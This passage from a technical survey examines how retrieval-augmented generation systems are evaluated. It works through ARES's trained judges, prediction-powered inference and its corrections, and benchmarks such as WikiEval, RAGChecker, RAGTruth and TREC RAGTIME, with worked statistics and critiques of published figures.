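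Saad-Falcon and colleagues then fine-tune three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a model with 304 million parameters, each to answer yes or no about one quality. ARES tests each judge on the human labels after every round of training and stops training after three rounds without improvement. Generating the synthetic data and training the judges each take several hours on a GPU with about 32 GB of memory. The finished judges run without a commercial model, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to filter the synthetic questions.

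These judges measure slightly different things from RAGAS. ARES judges a passage by whether it is relevant for answering the question, so a long passage with one decisive sentence can pass, while RAGAS's original formula lowers its score because of the other sentences. The ARES judge for answer relevance also takes the passage as input, and its training negatives include contradictory answers, so it would probably reject "Real Madrid" if the passage were the altered one that names FC Barcelona. RAGAS's answer relevance score doesn't use the passage.

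Like RAGAS, ARES would probably pass the false answer "FC Barcelona". If the altered passage is in the user's collection, FLAN-T5 might include that answer in a positive training example.

### Prediction-powered inference

ARES combines its judges' verdicts with human labels using prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). Judging thousands of answers costs little, so the share of a system's answers that each judge passes is precise, but it includes the judge's mistakes. Human labels avoid those mistakes but are expensive, so there are few of them and an estimate from them alone is imprecise.

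The judge scores a large set of $N$ unlabelled answers and a small set of $n$ answers that people have also labelled. If $f$ is the judge's verdict (1 for pass, 0 for fail) and $Y$ the human label, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f(X_j)\right)$$

where $\tilde{X}_i$ is an unlabelled answer and $X_j$ a labelled one. The second term is the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict, and it cancels the judge's bias on average. The variance of the estimate is

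$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ the variance of the differences. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

Suppose the faithfulness judge passes 80% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, people pass 70% and the judge passes 78%. The judge wrongly passes 24 of them and wrongly fails 8. The estimate is 80% plus 70% minus 78%, or 72%. The differences are −1 for the 24 wrong passes, +1 for the 8 wrong fails and 0 for the other 168, so

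$$\sigma_{Y-f}^2 = \frac{32}{200} - 0.08^2 = 0.1536 \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000} + \frac{0.1536}{200} = 0.00085$$

The margin is 5.7 points on each side. The 200 labels alone would give 70% with a margin of 6.4 points, and the developer would need about 248 labels to reduce that margin to 5.7. Adding the judge's verdicts on 2,000 answers therefore narrows the margin as much as 48 more labels would. Judging more answers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from measuring the judge's errors on only 200 cases. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, the margin would be 5.4 points.

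The human labels also determine what the corrected score measures. If people mark whether each answer follows from its passage, PPI estimates faithfulness. If they mark whether each answer is true, PPI estimates correctness, even with a judge trained on faithfulness. The judge would then disagree with people more often, and the confidence interval would usually be wider.

PPI makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but the basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution and that the judge is independent of the labelled data. ARES doesn't fully meet the independence assumption, because it uses the same labels to decide when to stop training the judge and to measure the judge's errors. The judge may therefore look slightly better on the labelled answers than on new ones. The effect is probably small, since ARES uses the labels only to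 choose between versions of the judge, not to adjust its weights. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a method for using the same labels for both purposes without this problem.

### Nine mock systems

To test whether ARES ranks systems correctly, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built mock systems of known quality. They made nine from each of six existing datasets, including Natural Questions, by mixing correct passages or answers with wrong ones. The share of correct ones rose in steps of 2.5 percentage points, from 70% in the worst system to 90% in the best.

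They compared each ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Nine systems make 36 pairs, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Each swapped pair lowers the score by about 0.056, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (35 − 1)/36, or 0.944. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count anything above 0.9 as a success, which allows at most one swapped pair.

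The table gives averages over the six datasets. Accuracy is the share of individual yes-or-no verdicts that were right.

| Method | Human labels | Tau, context relevance | Tau, answer relevance | Accuracy, context relevance | Accuracy, answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, 150 per system | 1,350 | 0.81 | 0.86 | – | – |
| RAGAS | None | 0.87 | 0.79 | 23.3% | 73.7% |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 judge with PPI | 300 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 74.5% | 73.0% |
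| ARES with PPI | 300 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 83.2% | 88.0% |

ARES ranked the systems better than human labels alone, with 78% fewer labels. Labels alone rank them poorly because 150 labels give a margin of error of about 6 points, while neighbouring systems differ by only 2.5 points.

PPI contributed little to the ranking. Without it, the ARES judges scored 0.88 and 0.89. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' table, PPI improved the ranking in eight of the twelve cells (six datasets by two qualities), by a single pair each time, and did not change it in the other four, although they write that it improved the ranking on every dataset.

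### How far ahead of RAGAS?

The most quoted result is ARES's average lead over RAGAS in accuracy on context relevance. The ARES paper gives it as 59.9 percentage points in the results and 59.3 in the introduction, and the table supports 59.9. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey, reports the lead as "up to 59.3 percentage points", but that figure is the average, not the maximum. On single datasets the lead ranged from 48 to 75 points.

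ARES's lead over RAGAS in ranking is much smaller. Its average gain in tau on context relevance is 0.065 in the text but about 0.055 in the table, which amounts to ordering one more pair of systems correctly out of 36. On answer relevance the gain is 0.132, or a little over two pairs. More than half of that comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, where RAGAS scored only 0.44. RAGAS ranked the systems better than ARES in two of the twelve comparisons (answer relevance on MultiRC and context relevance on ReCoRD) and equally well in one.

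RAGAS can rank systems well despite an accuracy of 23.3% because ranking depends on average scores, while accuracy depends on converting each score to yes or no. Under RAGAS's original formula for context relevance, a relevant ten-sentence passage with one useful sentence scored 0.1, so any cut-off near the middle would reject most relevant passages. But a system that retrieves more relevant passages still gets a higher average. RAGAS ran on GPT-3.5 here, and the same model reached 74.5% with a plain yes-or-no prompt, so the choice of model doesn't explain the low accuracy. Most of the 59.9-point gap therefore probably reflects the different definitions of context relevance.

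On average, ARES also appears only slightly more accurate than a judge that always answers yes. Such a judge would be right 80% of the time if the accuracy figures cover the nine mock systems equally, because on average 80% of those systems' passages are relevant. ARES averaged 83.2% and fell below 80% on Natural Questions and ReCoRD.

The mock systems may also favour ARES, because their errors were made in nearly the same way as most of its training negatives. Saad-Falcon and colleagues picked the wrong passages and answers at random, either from the same Wikipedia document as the right one or from a different one. A real retriever makes other mistakes, such as returning a passage about the right team in the wrong year.

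A test on real systems partly answers this objection. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined three retrievers with three generators, added the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues, and ran all ten systems on Natural Questions, Wizard of Wikipedia (a dialogue dataset) and FEVER (a dataset of claims to check). ARES averaged a tau of 0.91 for context relevance and, according to the text, 0.97 for answer relevance. RAGAS was about 0.15 lower on both, which means it misordered three or four more of the 45 pairs of systems. ARES's confidence intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time. Their average width was 7.4 points for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance.

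Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a generated answer as correct if it contained the dataset's reference answer, the same string matching that RGB uses. For answers, the tau result therefore shows that ARES can order systems much as a reference-based score would. *RAGXplain* (2025), which presents another evaluation tool, instead describes the two tau values as agreement with human preference rankings.

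The comparison is also old. It used RAGAS 0.0.18 and GPT-3.5, and Ragas has since replaced its context relevance formula. ARES has changed too, and its *RAG Evaluation Starter Guide* lets users choose the judge model. The table's results for a prompted GPT-3.5 judge suggest that training a judge may not always be worth the effort. With PPI, that judge came within 0.02 of ARES's tau on answer relevance, although its verdicts were 15 points less accurate.

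### Faithfulness and the width of the interval

The six datasets contain no answers that people have marked as hallucinated, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested faithfulness on two sets from the AIS benchmark. People had marked whether each generated answer in these sets was attributable to its passage. One set comes from Wizard of Wikipedia and the other from CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles.

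| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN and *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 707 | 510 |
| Human labels for PPI | 200 | 200 |
| Share of faithful answers, true value | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| Share of faithful answers, ARES's estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | 54.2% | 85.9% |

ARES's estimates were within 2.5 points of the true values. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that ARES can reliably distinguish faithful from hallucinated answers, but the judge's accuracy doesn't support this. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the judge was wrong about more than a third of the answers, and on the news articles it did slightly worse than a judge that called every answer faithful. The estimates were still close because PPI corrects the average even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The judge would be little help to a developer who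 wanted to know which answers were hallucinated.

An estimate from the 200 labels alone would probably have been about as close. That estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia and 2.5 on the news articles, and ARES was off by 2.0 and 2.4 points.

The judge may even have made the intervals wider. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact variance of plain PPI for yes-or-no verdicts. In the notation used here, it is

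$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{e - (p - \theta)^2}{n}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers the judge passes, $\theta$ the true share and $e$ the judge's error rate. Labels alone have a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. With an unlimited number of judged answers, plain PPI therefore gives a narrower interval only if $e - (p-\theta)^2$ is less than $\theta(1-\theta)$.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, $e$ is 0.375 and $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 0.248. To make up the difference, the judge's bias, $p - \theta$, would have to exceed about 0.36 in size, so at least 97% of its errors would have to be of one kind, either wrong passes or wrong fails. With 707 judged answers, the PPI margin would be 9.2 points if the errors were evenly balanced, compared with 6.9 for the labels alone, and it would still be slightly wider than 6.9 if every error were of the same kind. On the news articles,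 no pattern of errors would make plain PPI better than the labels alone, and balanced errors would give a margin of 6.3 points, compared with 4.8. These figures assume that the judge was as accurate on the labelled answers as on the whole set.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) note in *PPI++* that the original PPI method's intervals can be worse than those from the labels alone when predictions are inaccurate. The judge also needs to be more accurate when the system is good. If its errors are balanced, it needs to be right more than 79% of the time to be useful for a system whose answers people would pass 70% of the time, and more than 91% of the time for one whose answers they would pass 90% of the time.

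### Giving a weak judge less weight

PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(X_j)\right) \qquad \hat{\lambda} = \frac{\widehat{\text{Cov}}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\widehat{\text{Var}}(f)}$$

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate $\hat{\lambda}$ is the weight that should make the interval narrowest, so it is near 0 when the judge's predictions are unrelated to the human labels.

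Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. It uses the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of bad answers it fails), then works back from the judge's pass rate $\hat{p}$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{RG} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

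In the earlier example with 200 labels, the judge passed 132 of the 140 good answers and failed 36 of the 60 bad ones, so $q_1$ is 0.943 and $q_0$ is 0.60. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Estimate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | 1.8 |
| Labels alone | 70.0% | 6.4 |
| Plain PPI | 72.0% | 5.7 |
| PPI++ ($\lambda$ = 0.64) | 71.3% | 5.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 73.7% | 8.8 |

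The judge alone has the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. PPI++ does best, and with 200 labels it is about as precise as 300 labels used alone. Rogan–Gladen is less precise than the labels alone because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is only 0.54 here, and this magnifies every error in the numerator. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, with large samples, plain PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

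On Wizard of Wikipedia, PPI++ would have avoided the wider interval but added little precision. If the judge's errors were balanced, combining its 707 verdicts with the 200 human labels would have been about as precise as using 210 human labels alone.

Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, found about the same on a real system. They followed ARES's approach, with PPI++ and GPT-4o as the judge, to evaluate an assistant that answers an investment fund's questions about companies the fund might buy. They asked each of 121 questions 20 times because the assistant's answers varied. They then checked whether each sentence followed from the sources it cited.

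| Topic | Human labels | Judge's verdicts | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Labels' worth after PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 140 | 3,985 | 79% | 67% | 156 |
| IT | 141 | 3,799 | 80% | 73% | 142 |
| Human resources | 139 | 2,408 | 88% | 82% | 162 |

More than 10,000 verdicts were about as useful as 40 human labels. For relevance, where the team had only about 30 labels per topic, the verdicts were worth at most three more labels. The judge also overstated the share of relevant IT answers by a factor of two. In a simulation based on the finance figures, the judge had to agree with people 93% of the time before 140 labels combined with its verdicts were as useful as 375 labels alone. Martinon and colleagues note that writing a prompt good enough to reach that level can take longer than another round of labelling.

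Scarce labels also weaken PPI++, because it must estimate $\lambda$ from them. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between judge and labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.08 for ARES's 150 labels, which most judges should meet, and 0.19 for the 29 labels that Martinon and colleagues had on some topics. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual version of PPI++ tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other fixes this.

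By 2026, developers could get PPI from software libraries, and researchers had extended it to more kinds of score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to Precision@K, the share of the top $K$ retrieved documents that are relevant. The adaptation is needed because people label single documents, while Precision@K is calculated for a whole query. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a library called GLIDE and warns that a confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, which rules out adding labels until two systems' intervals no longer overlap.

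### One label set for many systems

ARES needs fewer human labels partly because it reuses one labelled set for every system it compares. But PPI assumes that the labelled answers resemble the unlabelled ones, which may not be true when they come from different systems.

With one shared labeled set, plain PPI adds the same correction to every system's score, so the systems stay in the order the judge ranked them. The gaps between their scores will be wrong, even if the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them. Take the judge from the earlier example, which passes 94.3% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and whose shared correction is −8 points. If people would pass 70% of system A's answers, the judge passes 78% and the corrected score is 70%. If people would pass 90% of system B's answers, the judge passes 88.9% and the corrected score is 80.9%. The real gap is 20 points, but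 ARES would report 11.

If the judge's errors differ between systems, it can rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's responses than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Plain PPI with one shared label set would give the same figure. Rogan–Gladen with shared labels put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

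PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model before trusting any comparison, and weakening the claim when they are low or differ widely. That check needs labels from every model, so it requires much of the labeling that a shared set is meant to avoid.

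The problem may not always be serious, since ARES's intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time in a test on ten real systems. But each system retrieved one passage and answered mostly short questions, so their answers may have been more alike than those of two assistants with different styles.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, offer a more direct way to compare two systems. People label both systems' outputs for the same inputs, and PPI estimates the difference between the systems. The share of labels that the judge saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in judge scores. With a correlation of 0.6, the judge would save about 36% of the labels. Even a judge that tended to score the worse output higher would help, because squaring removes the sign. Gao and colleagues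 tested the method on six machine translation datasets, not on RAG, and labelling every system's outputs still takes more human work than labelling ARES's shared set.

### How many labels, and how far a judge can travel

Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend at least 150 labels. The project's software page lists a minimum of 50 and an ideal of several hundred. The table gives the average tau over three datasets and two qualities for different numbers of labels.

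| Labels | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the main experiment, the judges without PPI correction averaged 0.88 on the same three datasets. ARES therefore needed about 200 labels to match its uncorrected judges, and with the recommended minimum of 150 it ranked the systems slightly worse than they did. With 50 labels, it put about seven of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

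A correction shared by all systems can't cause this, because it doesn't change their order. The correction in these experiments may have differed between systems, in which case small label sets would have added random errors larger than the 2.5-point gaps. Or the judges may have been worse, because ARES also uses the labels to decide when to stop training. Results also vary between runs. For context relevance on Natural Questions with 300 labels, tau is 0.94 in one table and 0.89 in another. That difference amounts to one more misordered pair of systems, and it is as large as most of the gains from PPI.

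Replacing the 300 human labels with 500 from GPT-4 lowered tau in five of six cases, by up to 0.17, even though there were more of them. The corrected score then estimates how GPT-4 would label the answers, so it keeps any bias GPT-4 has. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that labels in specialised fields such as law and medicine may have to come from experts.

Trained judges gave mixed results on new datasets. A judge trained on Natural Questions and applied to FEVER marked answer relevance correctly only 28.4% of the time, yet it ranked the systems with a tau of 0.89, better than a judge trained on FEVER itself (0.78). Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit PPI with making up for the lost accuracy. Another possible explanation for the high tau is that a judge that rejects nearly everything can still rank systems correctly if it accepts good answers slightly more often than bad ones.

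Larger changes made the rankings much less accurate. With a judge trained on Natural Questions, tau was 0.33 for questions in other languages, 0.28 for matching questions to computer code and 0.38 for extracting entities from text. If these tests also used nine systems, 11 to 13 of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order, compared with an average of 18 for a random ranking. For changes this large, ARES needs new passages and example questions to train new judges.

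## Testing the judges against human labels

The human labels in ARES correct an average score for one user's data, so other people can't use them to find out how good the judge is. That requires running different judges on a fixed set of outputs that people have labelled. Tang and Yang's second criticism, that RAGAS and ARES "do not introduce benchmarking datasets", raises the question of whether either tool came with such a set.

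### What the criticism could mean

Tang and Yang probably meant a benchmark for RAG systems, because they present MultiHop-RAG, with its collection, questions, answers and evidence, as a complement to existing evaluations. In that sense they were right about both RAGAS and ARES, which score whatever questions and documents the user supplies, so two users may share no questions or documents.

Their sentence could also mean that neither tool came with data for checking its judge, but RAGAS did. Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset in which people had judged faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance, so they built and released WikiEval. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on existing datasets.

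In both approaches, a language model can write test questions from the user's own documents.

Without a shared benchmark for systems, scores from different organizations are hard to compare. If a bank reports a faithfulness of 0.93 over its product manuals and a hospital reports 0.88 over its clinical guidelines, the bank may have the better system, or it may have easier questions, clearer documents or a more lenient judge.

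This is mainly a problem for people choosing between systems. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, distinguish a user, who wants one number for comparing systems on a benchmark, from a developer, who wants to know which part of a system to fix. A developer can compare two versions of one system on private documents if the questions and the judge stay the same. To compare their systems, the bank and the hospital would need to run both on the same public questions, and the results would be weak evidence of how either system handles its own files.

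### Fifty pairs from Wikipedia

WikiEval covers 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the training cutoff of the ChatGPT model that Es and colleagues used. ChatGPT wrote a question from each page's introduction and answered it with that introduction as context. Es and colleagues then produced a worse alternative for each of the three qualities.

| Quality | Better item | Worse item |
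|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ChatGPT's answer, written with the introduction | ChatGPT's answer, written without it |
| Answer relevance | The same answer | ChatGPT's reply to an instruction to answer "in an incomplete manner" |
| Context relevance | The introduction | The introduction plus sentences from pages that link to it |

Two annotators chose the better item in each pair. They agreed on about 95% of the pairs for faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% for answer relevance, and settled the rest by discussion. Es and colleagues don't say that they hid how each item was produced from the annotators, so the choices may not have been blind. A judge earns a point when it gives the higher score to the item that the annotators chose.

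Es and colleagues compared RAGAS with two simpler uses of the same model, GPT-3.5. In one, they asked it to score each item from 0 to 10, and in the other, they asked it to pick the better item.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct choice | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Guessing would score 0.50. With 50 pairs, the 95% margins on the RAGAS figures are about 6, 11 and 13 points. RAGAS's 23-point lead over direct scoring on faithfulness is too large to be chance. Its 7-point lead on context relevance amounts to only three or four pairs and could easily be chance.

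Part of the lead may come from ties. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 will often be the same for both items, and Es and colleagues broke such ties at random, so many of them counted as errors. An average of cosine similarities almost never ties.

The test also checks only whether a judge scores the better answer higher. A judge that always gave the better answer 0.31 and the worse one 0.30 would get a perfect result, so a high result doesn't show that a score of 0.8 means the context supports 80% of the claims. The worse answers were also deliberately worse. ChatGPT wrote them without the introduction, and because it could not have learned about most of these events, it had to invent an answer or admit that it didn't know. Real systems make subtler mistakes, such as merging two dates from the right passage.

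A retest in *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that WikiEval's faithfulness pairs are easy. It covered several judges, along with measures that only compare wording. In this table a tie counts as half a point.

| Method | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Llama 3.1 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.910 |
| ARES, as a prompt only | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.920 |
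| RAGChecker | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.962 |

ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, scored 0.90 without any language model. An answer written from a passage tends to reuse its words, so counting shared words is enough to identify it nine times out of ten. RAGAS with GPT-4o got only two more of the 50 pairs right, and did no better than GPT-3.5 had in 2023. WikiEval therefore can't show whether newer judges have improved, because the old result was already close to the maximum score.

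The yes-or-no format of the ARES prompt also produced many ties. With Llama as the judge, both answers got the same verdict in 16% of the pairs. Li and colleagues used the prompt without the training or statistical correction that define ARES, so their figures don't measure the full ARES method.

### Which of two real answers people prefer

Ru and colleagues built a harder test from the output of real systems. They combined two retrievers with four generators (GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3) to make eight systems, and ran them on questions from ten domains, including finance, biomedicine and novels. For each of the 28 possible pairs of systems, they took one question from each domain, which gave 280 pairs of answers. Two annotators compared each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality, on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

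Ru and colleagues then measured the Pearson correlation between the difference in two answers' automatic scores and the human preference. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They used Llama 3 70B as the judge wherever a method needed one.

| Method | Uses a reference answer? | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | No | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
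| RAGAS answer relevance | No | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ARES faithfulness, as a prompt | No | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ARES answer relevance, as a prompt | No | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| RAGAS answer correctness | Yes | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| RAGAS answer similarity | Yes | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | Yes | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| The other annotator | – | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

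With 280 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.12 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Neither of the original RAGAS scores for answers exceeds that threshold, but every method that compares the answer with a reference does, including one that only counts shared words.

These figures don't show that the judges misread the passages, because people were choosing the more correct answer, not the more faithful one. In RAGChecker's own measurements of the eight systems, the one that combined word matching with GPT-4 had the lowest faithfulness, 87.9%, but the second-highest overall score. GPT-4 drew on its own knowledge more than the other generators did, which lowered its faithfulness but often produced a correct claim.

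The result weakens the hope that reference-free scores could serve as "proxies for correctness", as Es and colleagues put it. For these systems and questions, the scores were nearly useless for predicting which answer people would call more correct.

The test favours reference-based methods, though. To make the work easier, Ru and colleagues showed the annotators critiques in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer. RAGChecker works in nearly the same way, splitting the answer and the reference into claims and checking each set against the other text. RAGChecker is also scored with a different metric in each column, the one that matches the question put to the annotators, while each row for the other tools shows one fixed metric.

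Li and colleagues reran the correctness comparison with newer judges. RAGChecker's correlation was 0.46 with Llama 3.1 70B, 0.50 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.50 with GPT-4o, so changing the judge made little difference. The correlation for the prompted version of ARES rose to between 0.35 and 0.42, but Li and colleagues may have set it up differently. The two human annotators correlated at only 0.64 with each other, which limits how high any method's correlation can be.

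### Errors that arose naturally

The largest early set of human labels for faithfulness was *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), published a few weeks before MultiHop-RAG. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 inputs, without trying to provoke mistakes. The tasks were answering questions, summarizing news articles, and describing businesses from structured data. Two annotators marked the exact words in each response that the source did not support, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked passages.

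The errors can be subtle. A passage about ultrasound scans says that 3D scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model advised booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which contradicts the passage even though both numbers appear in it.

Annotators also had to decide how to label claims that may be true but aren't in the source, such as the name of a local officer. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues count these as unsupported but mark them separately, so that teams with a looser definition of faithfulness can leave them out.

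They then tested judges on responses to 450 of the inputs. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain an unsupported passage, and recall is the share of such responses that the judge flags.

| Judge and task | Precision | Recall | Flags for every response that people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, question answering | 33.2% | 90.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo, news summaries | 31.5% | 97.6% | 3.1 |
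| GPT-4-turbo, business descriptions | 64.3% | 100% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, all tasks | 46.9% | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, all tasks | 76.9% | 80.7% | 1.0 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of responses the judge flagged as faulty divided by the number people did. GPT-4-turbo missed very little, but it flagged about twice as many responses as people did, and nearly three times as many in question answering. On business descriptions it may have flagged almost everything. In the whole corpus, 68.6% of those responses have an error, so a judge that flagged them all would have a precision near GPT-4-turbo's 64.3%. A developer who trusted its judgments would think the system far less faithful than it was.

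Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, did better after training on the rest of RAGTruth. It flagged about the right number of responses, but still missed a fifth of the faulty ones. This supports the idea behind ARES, that a small judge trained for the task can beat a large one that is only prompted. However, Niu and colleagues trained their judge on thousands of human labels, while ARES trains on synthetic examples.

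GPT-4-turbo is long out of date, and its prompt differed from the one RAGAS uses to check an answer claim by claim. But researchers still test detectors on RAGTruth. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it, and *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses its question-answering part.

The responses have aged along with the judges. Five of the six generators were GPT-3.5 or open models from 2023, and Llama 2 7B made an unsupported claim in 510 of its 989 answers to questions, compared with 48 for GPT-4. A judge's precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If 43% of answers are unfaithful, as in RAGTruth, its precision is

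$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.43}{0.9 \times 0.43 + 0.1 \times 0.57} = 0.87$$

If a stronger generator is unfaithful only 5% of the time, the same judge's precision falls to 0.32, so about two in three of its warnings are false. A good result on RAGTruth therefore doesn't carry over to a system built on a better model. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since the trained detector found subtle errors less often than evident ones. *LUMINA* (2025), a detection method, partly updates RAGTruth by adding labelled responses from Llama 3 8B.

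### Labels written by models

Human labels are expensive, so some newer sets for testing judges use labels from a language model. In *RAGBench* (2024), a language model labelled about 100,000 examples for four qualities, including whether the answer keeps to the context and whether it uses all the relevant information. The labels correlate highly with human judgements, according to the paper. A 400-million-parameter model trained on these labels performed about as well as judges with billions of parameters.

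In HalluRAG, which *LUMINA* also uses, GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences, three open models answered them, GPT-4o labelled the answers, and people verified the labels.

A judge can score well on a model-labelled test set by agreeing with the labeller, even when the labeller is wrong. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 5% of the answers and the human check misses those cases. A GPT-4o judge that repeated the same mistakes could score 100%, while a judge that was always right would score 95%. Such sets are useful for training and for finding very poor judges, but they can't settle which of two good judges is better. Parts of RAGBench avoid the problem, such as a set of questions about car manuals that already had human labels.

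### Shared tasks

In a shared task, many teams run their systems on the same questions. The questions and documents can serve as a benchmark for systems, and once people have labelled the submissions, the labels can serve as a benchmark for judges. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tasks, held one in 2025 called RAGTIME, in which systems wrote reports from documents in several languages. The organisers' annotators checked whether each report answered a list of set questions and whether each sentence followed from the documents it cited.

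In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) used those labels to test automatic scores. They ranked the submitted systems by each score and used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with the human ones. The judges in the current version of the work are Qwen3.5 models.

| Method | Coverage of the set questions | Support from cited documents |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.17 | 0.46 |
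| ARGUE, which judges whole sentences | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| MIRAGE, which judges single claims | 0.78 | 0.79 |

A tau of 0.79 means that about nine in ten pairs of systems are in the right order. Judges from 2025 and 2026 can evidently rank real systems on citation support much as people do, at least when they check one claim at a time. RAGAS also splits answers into claims, but Martin and colleagues didn't test it on RAGTIME.

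Martin and colleagues did adapt RAGAS to WikiVideo, where systems write articles from videos. Rankings by RAGAS faithfulness had an average tau of 0.18 with people's overall ratings and 0.03 with people's checks of whether the videos supported each claim. MIRAGE's support score had a tau of 0.73 with those checks. This is a poor test of RAGAS, which was never meant for video. Martin and colleagues had to check each claim against one video at a time, and RAGAS uses only what a system retrieved, while people checked claims against all the relevant videos. The comparison also covers only three versions of one system and ten topics.

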